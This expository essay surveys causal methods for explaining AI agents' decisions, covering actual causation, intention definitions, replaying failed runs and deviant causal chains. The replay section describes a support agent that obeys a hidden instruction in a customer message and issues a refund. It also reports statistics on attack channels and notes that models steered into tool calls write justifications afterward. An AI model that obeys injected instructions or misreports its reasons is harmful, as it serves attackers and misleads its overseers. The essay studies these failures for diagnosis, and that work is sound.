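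Everitt and colleagues apply the criteria to a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their graph, race influences which school an applicant attended, and the school influences the grade, but gender doesn't affect the grade. Race therefore has a response incentive and gender has none. Every optimal predictor would give some applicants a different prediction if their race had been different, even though race isn't an input. If the university removes high school from the inputs, the response incentive disappears, but race then acquires value of information. Any new input that reveals race could make the predictions unfair again.

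Both definitions describe optimal policies, so a real language model might still respond to the greeting.

### When either of two reasons would have been enough

To explain a single call, we need to know which facts caused it. The simplest test is whether the agent would still have called if a fact had been different. This test fails when the agent had more than one sufficient reason to call.

Suppose the agent also calls its tool whenever the user asks for a source. Let Q be whether the user asked for one. The agent's rule is now:

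- D = call if L = yes or Q = yes, otherwise answer

A user asks an agent for yesterday's exchange rate and a source for it, and the agent calls a tool to look them up. The agent would still have made the call to find a source if the rate hadn't needed a lookup, or to find the rate if the user hadn't wanted a source. According to the simple test, then, neither fact caused the call.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation to handle such cases. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, state it as three conditions. One or more facts are an actual cause of an event if:

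- the facts and the event all occurred;
- changing the facts would have prevented the event, if we may hold some other variables at the values they actually had;
- no smaller set of these facts meets the first two conditions.

Changing L alone or Q alone doesn't prevent the call, whatever we hold fixed, but changing both does. The two facts together are therefore an actual cause of the call, and each is part of a cause.

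The clause about holding other variables fixed handles cases where a backup would have produced the same outcome. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, while Billy stands ready to throw his own if she doesn't. If Suzy hadn't thrown, the bottle would still have broken, because Billy would have thrown. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy didn't throw, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause.

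The tool-calling agent might work like this too. Suppose its program first checks whether the user wants a source. If so, it calls the tool immediately. If not, it checks whether the request needs a lookup. We add a variable for whether this second check triggers a call. When the user wanted both the rate and a source, the second check never ran. If we hold the new variable fixed at its actual value and change Q, the agent doesn't call the tool. So the wish for a source caused the call, and the need for a lookup did not contribute.

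The two versions of the program call the tool on the same requests, so the engineer can't tell from a log of requests and calls which explanation is correct. She has to look at how the program reaches its choice.

### Explaining a game-playing agent to people

Researchers used causal models to explain the behaviour of reinforcement-learning agents before language-model agents became common. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, built such a model for an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Their graph had four actions and nine variables, such as the number of barracks and the number of destroyed enemy units. Each arrow was labelled with the action that produced the effect. The researchers drew the arrows by hand, and a program estimated the strength of each effect from the agent's training games.

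To explain why the agent did something, the system follows the arrows from the action to the reward and reports the beginning and end of the chain. To explain why the agent didn't do something else, it compares two chains. For example, its explanation for why the agent didn't build barracks is that supply depots were more desirable, because the agent needed more of them to destroy enemy units and buildings.

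Madumal and colleagues tested these explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. Each participant watched clips of the agent playing and could ask why it had or hadn't taken an action. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next move. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
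| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables only | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The simpler causal explanations did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than a list of relevant variables (p = 0.034). The detailed version wasn't significantly better than either. None of the explanations significantly affected how much people trusted the agent. The improvement was also modest, since a participant who always said "I don't know" would have scored 8.

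These explanations describe what an action is good for in the game, assuming the agent is pursuing the reward. They don't come from the network that chose the action, so an agent that built supply depots out of habit would get the same explanation as one that built them because it was short of them. The participants' better predictions show that the assumption worked reasonably well for this agent.

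### Replaying a failed run

A language-model agent may take dozens of steps before it makes an obvious mistake. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call for the refund only carries out what the agent decided a step earlier, so a developer who tries to fix that call is working on the wrong step.

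Shah's method finds the step responsible for a bad outcome by experiment. It treats the run as a structural causal model, in which each action depends on chance and on everything the agent has seen so far. For each step, the method keeps the earlier steps as they were and has the same agent choose again and continue to the end. It repeats this many times and records how often the run still ends badly.

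If the agent chooses again at an early, harmless step, it also chooses again at every later step, including the one that mattered. An early step can therefore seem to have caused the outcome when it didn't. To avoid this error, Shah attributes the outcome to the latest step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference, since the outcome is fixed after that.

When a failure needs two mistakes, the separate effects of the two steps can add up to more than their combined effect. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, as they did, and each goes wrong 30 percent of the time when the agent chooses again. If we keep one mistake and let the agent choose again at the other step, the failure rate falls from 1 to 0.3, a difference of 0.7. The same is true if we swap the steps, so the two differences add up to 1.4. But if the agent chooses again at both steps, the failure rate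 falls to 0.09, a difference of only 0.91.

Shah divides this total using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over all possible orders of adding the steps. Restoring the first mistake raises the failure rate by 0.21 (from 0.09 to 0.3) if the other step is still random, and by 0.7 (from 0.3 to 1) if the other mistake is already in place. The first mistake's share is the average of these increases, 0.455, which is half of 0.91. In a test on an artificial model with this structure, the program estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistakes. So far, Shah has tested the method only on artificial models in which the correct answer is known.

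Other researchers replace a step in a failed run with a better one. *CausalFlow* (2026) looks for steps whose replacement makes the run succeed. Like the simple test for causes, this method can miss a mistake if a second mistake would have made the run fail anyway.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use replacement actions to grade models that diagnose other agents' failures. They collected 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, by agents working in the simulated back office of an online shop. A diagnosing model reads the whole run and proposes one replacement action. Five times, a program restores the situation just before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue. It also replays the agent's original action five times from the same point, because an agent may succeed on a second try without help. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

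The best of 13 models scored 51.3 percentage points, though the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. There were five failures that no model repaired. One strong model did 17.1 points worse when it had to intervene at the last step, so intervening then is often too late. A model that could explain a failure also couldn't necessarily prevent one. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs, but the worst of five models at supervising a run as it happened.

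Canale and Soulis note that a repair can work without undoing the earliest cause. For example, an agent might misread the refund policy at step 10 and refund the wrong amount at step 40. Making it reopen the policy at step 39 could prevent the wrong refund, even though nothing had gone wrong at step 39.

### What a replay has to reproduce

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should test the claim by changing the history and running the agent again. Researchers more often have a person or a language model read the log and name the cause, which can mislead. In one collection of attacks on AI agents, they found that 84.9 percent of the successful attacks reached the agent through responses from online services. This does not show that such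 responses are especially dangerous, because the attacks in 84.6 percent of the tasks they could classify used this channel. After adjusting for the kind of attack, they found no clear difference between online services and other channels.

Changing the history can reveal causes that a reader would overlook. In an experiment cited by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues gave models the same false claim under different labels. How often a model explicitly corrected the claim changed by 23 to 93 percentage points depending on whether the claim appeared as the model's own thought or as something from a user, tool or memory.

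A replay is only informative if it starts from the same situation as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and restored each state several times. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. This happened because the saved states didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined the failures, so each copy restarted the sequence. When the researchers saved the position too, every copy matched the original. The mismatches never changed a task's final result, and a fixed program stood in for the agent, so the experiment doesn't show how much they matter for a language model.

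To find out what would have happened in a particular run, an engineer has to replay it with the same random numbers. In a structural causal model, this question means changing one variable and keeping all the background factors, including the random numbers, as they were. Replaying with new random numbers shows what usually happens after the change. An exact replay may be impossible for models that run on a company's servers, because the same input doesn't always produce the same output. The engineer then has to run many replays of both the original and the changed history and compare the averages.

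### What was the agent trying to achieve?

We can know exactly what caused an agent's action without knowing what the action was for. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say that an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good had the outcome been guaranteed under that action too.

Suppose the agent looks up an exchange rate, which gives it the right answer and incurs a charge of 0.2. The lookup is worth 0.8, and answering directly is worth 0.

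- If the right answer had been guaranteed anyway, answering directly would have been worth 1. The agent would not have called, so it intended to get the right answer.
- If the charge had been due anyway, answering directly would have been worth −0.2. The agent would still have called, so it didn't intend to incur the charge.

The agent foresaw the charge but didn't want it. Ward and colleagues compare this to a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy someone else's car. Their definition matches what lawyers call direct intent. A broader legal notion, indirect intent, includes side effects that an agent was almost certain to cause, and by that standard this agent did intend the charge.

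When an agent has several reasons for an action, guaranteeing one outcome may not be enough to change its choice. Suppose the call also finds the source that the user wanted, worth another 1, so that the call is worth 1.8 in total. If only the right answer were guaranteed, answering directly would be worth 1, and the agent would still make the call to get the source. The same holds if only the source were guaranteed. If both were guaranteed, answering directly would be worth 2, and the agent wouldn't call. Ward and colleagues look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the agent choose another action, and count everything in that set as intended. The charge isn't in the set, because guaranteeing the other two outcomes is enough to stop the agent from calling.

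An agent's intentions depend on which alternatives its action is compared with. On an easy request, the agent gets a utility of 1 by answering directly and would have got 0.8 by calling. The reply would have been right either way, so compared with calling, the agent's only aim in answering directly was to avoid the charge. If it could also have refused to reply, for a utility of 0, then compared with refusing, its aim was to give the right answer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, whose earlier definition has the same core, let the modeller choose which alternatives to consider. They suggest comparing the action with doing nothing, or with what other people expected the agent to do.

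The two definitions differ in which outcomes they count as intended. For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent intends the best outcome that it thinks its action might have. Ward and colleagues object with the example of a recommendation algorithm that tries to maximize how long people watch. The best outcome for the algorithm is that a user falls asleep with the app running. This sometimes happens, but the algorithm can't cause it. By the earlier definition, the algorithm intends people to watch only when they are asleep. Ward and colleagues prove that their own definition never has this result, because it implies that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

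### Testing for intentions

An engineer can apply the definition experimentally by putting yesterday's exchange rate in the agent's instructions and seeing whether it stops calling the tool. She can also replace the charge per call with a fixed monthly fee and see whether the agent keeps calling it. Reading the agent's written reasoning is less reliable, since models that researchers had steered into a tool call often wrote a justification for the call.

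Ward and colleagues prove that such experiments identify an agent's intentions if it always chooses as well as possible and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. Like Kenton and colleagues' test for agents, the method depends on the system adapting to changes.

They apply it to two agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so it hadn't been running there to get the coin. The other agent had trained with coins in many places. It no longer headed for the end of the level when the coin was in front of it, so this agent did intend to get the coin.

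Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. In one conversation, they told it to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting once the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead. By their definition, it intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

In another conversation, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition leads to the strange conclusion that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped helping once he said he knew how. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, the name may have made GPT-4 give more weight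 to avoiding harm.

On either reading, the added sentence guaranteed an outcome but also gave the model new information about the request or changed its priorities, so it wasn't a clean intervention. The engineer's test could have the same problem, because an agent that finds the exchange rate in its instructions might conclude that she doesn't want it to use the tool. She could check by adding an equally prominent but irrelevant exchange rate and seeing whether the agent still calls the tool. These examples also show only one conversation for each version of the prompt, and a model's replies can vary from one run to the next.

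Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner support their approach with experiments on people by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues. Participants judged whether someone may divert a runaway trolley from a track with people on it to a track where it will kill one man. More of them approved when the diversion saved more people, or when it saved the decision maker's brother instead of a stranger. So people take the decision maker's preferences into account when they judge an action, as the formal definitions do. The experiments don't test whether people would agree with the definitions about what someone intended.

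### The climber who lets go by accident

A decision can cause exactly the behaviour that was decided on without explaining it in the right way. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a climber whose companion has slipped and is hanging from his rope. The climber knows he can save himself by letting go, and the thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident.

Suppose he has already decided to let go, and that having decided is what unnerves him. The decision could then release the rope by two routes:

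- decision → deliberate release → rope slips
- decision → trembling → rope slips

In the accident, the climber's hand trembles and the rope slips before he acts on his decision to let go. If he had decided to hold on, he wouldn't have trembled, so his decision is an actual cause of the slip. The slip is also what he had decided to bring about, but he didn't let go on purpose. Philosophers call the route through the trembling a deviant causal chain.

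Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that when the rope slipped, the climber had no alternative. By their definition, nobody intends an action that was the only one available. This gives the right verdict, but the modeller still has to do the hard part, which is working out whether the climber had lost control of his hand. She has to know that he had before she can remove "hold on" from his list of options.

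They also discuss a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, as do Ward and colleagues. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The plan makes him so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Both definitions imply that Louis didn't intend this death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was and didn't want to run over a stranger. This reply doesn't help with the climber, who knows that letting go will save him.

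Spohn's reflexive decision graphs also distinguish the two cases. They represent the deliberate release as a square whose only parent is the decision, and the trembling as a circle, an ordinary side effect of the decision. A decision then explains an event as something the agent did only if its influence runs through a square. The modeller still needs some way to tell which events should be squares.

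She could change the details of the decision. If the climber had decided to let go on the count of three, a deliberate release would have come on three, but trembling would have opened his hand whenever it started. When someone acts on purpose, what he does depends on exactly what he decided, not just on whether the decision frightened him.

This test is useful for AI agents, which can also have deviant chains. Suppose an agent's written reasoning ends with a plan to delete a temporary file. Before the agent issues any command, a badly written program finds the word "delete" and a file name in the reasoning, and deletes the file. The decision caused the deletion, and the deletion matches the decision. But the program would also have deleted the file if the agent had written that it must not delete it. A log that records only the plan and the deletion would make this look like an ordinary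 action. If the program instead carried out every detail of the agent's plan correctly, including a decision not to delete, we might reasonably regard it as the agent's normal way of acting.

### What if the graph is wrong?

Someone has to supply the graph that all of these explanations depend on. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the modeller must know the causal relationships to apply their criteria, but they say this is easier for AI systems than for many other subjects, because the relationships often follow from how the designers built the agent and its objective. An agent's log also records the order of its steps and the inputs to each one. It doesn't record what happened inside the model, and the engineer would have to look there to distinguish the two programs that call the tool on the same requests.

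A program can learn some of the graph from data. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes a system that learns the arrows, which Madumal and colleagues had to draw by hand. A person still has to specify which variables make up the environment.

To identify an agent's intentions, we need to get two causal graphs right, the agent's and the observer's. The agent acts on its own view of the world, while the observer uses hers to interpret its behaviour. In their experiments, Ward and colleagues assume that the two views match, which may be why the explosives example went wrong.

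The choice of variables can also change the explanation, even when every arrow is correct. In one version of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main track, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man on the loop. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that if the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, someone who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, the same person intends his death. They consider the single variable appropriate when the person can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

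Whether the agent intended to pay for the tool call also depends on how the variables are chosen. If a single variable, "a paid lookup", covered both the answer and the charge, then under that model the agent would have intended to pay. An engineer can check whether the agent treats the two as one thing by changing only the price. If the agent calls the tool less often when the price goes up, it distinguishes the answer from the charge, and her model should have a separate variable for each.
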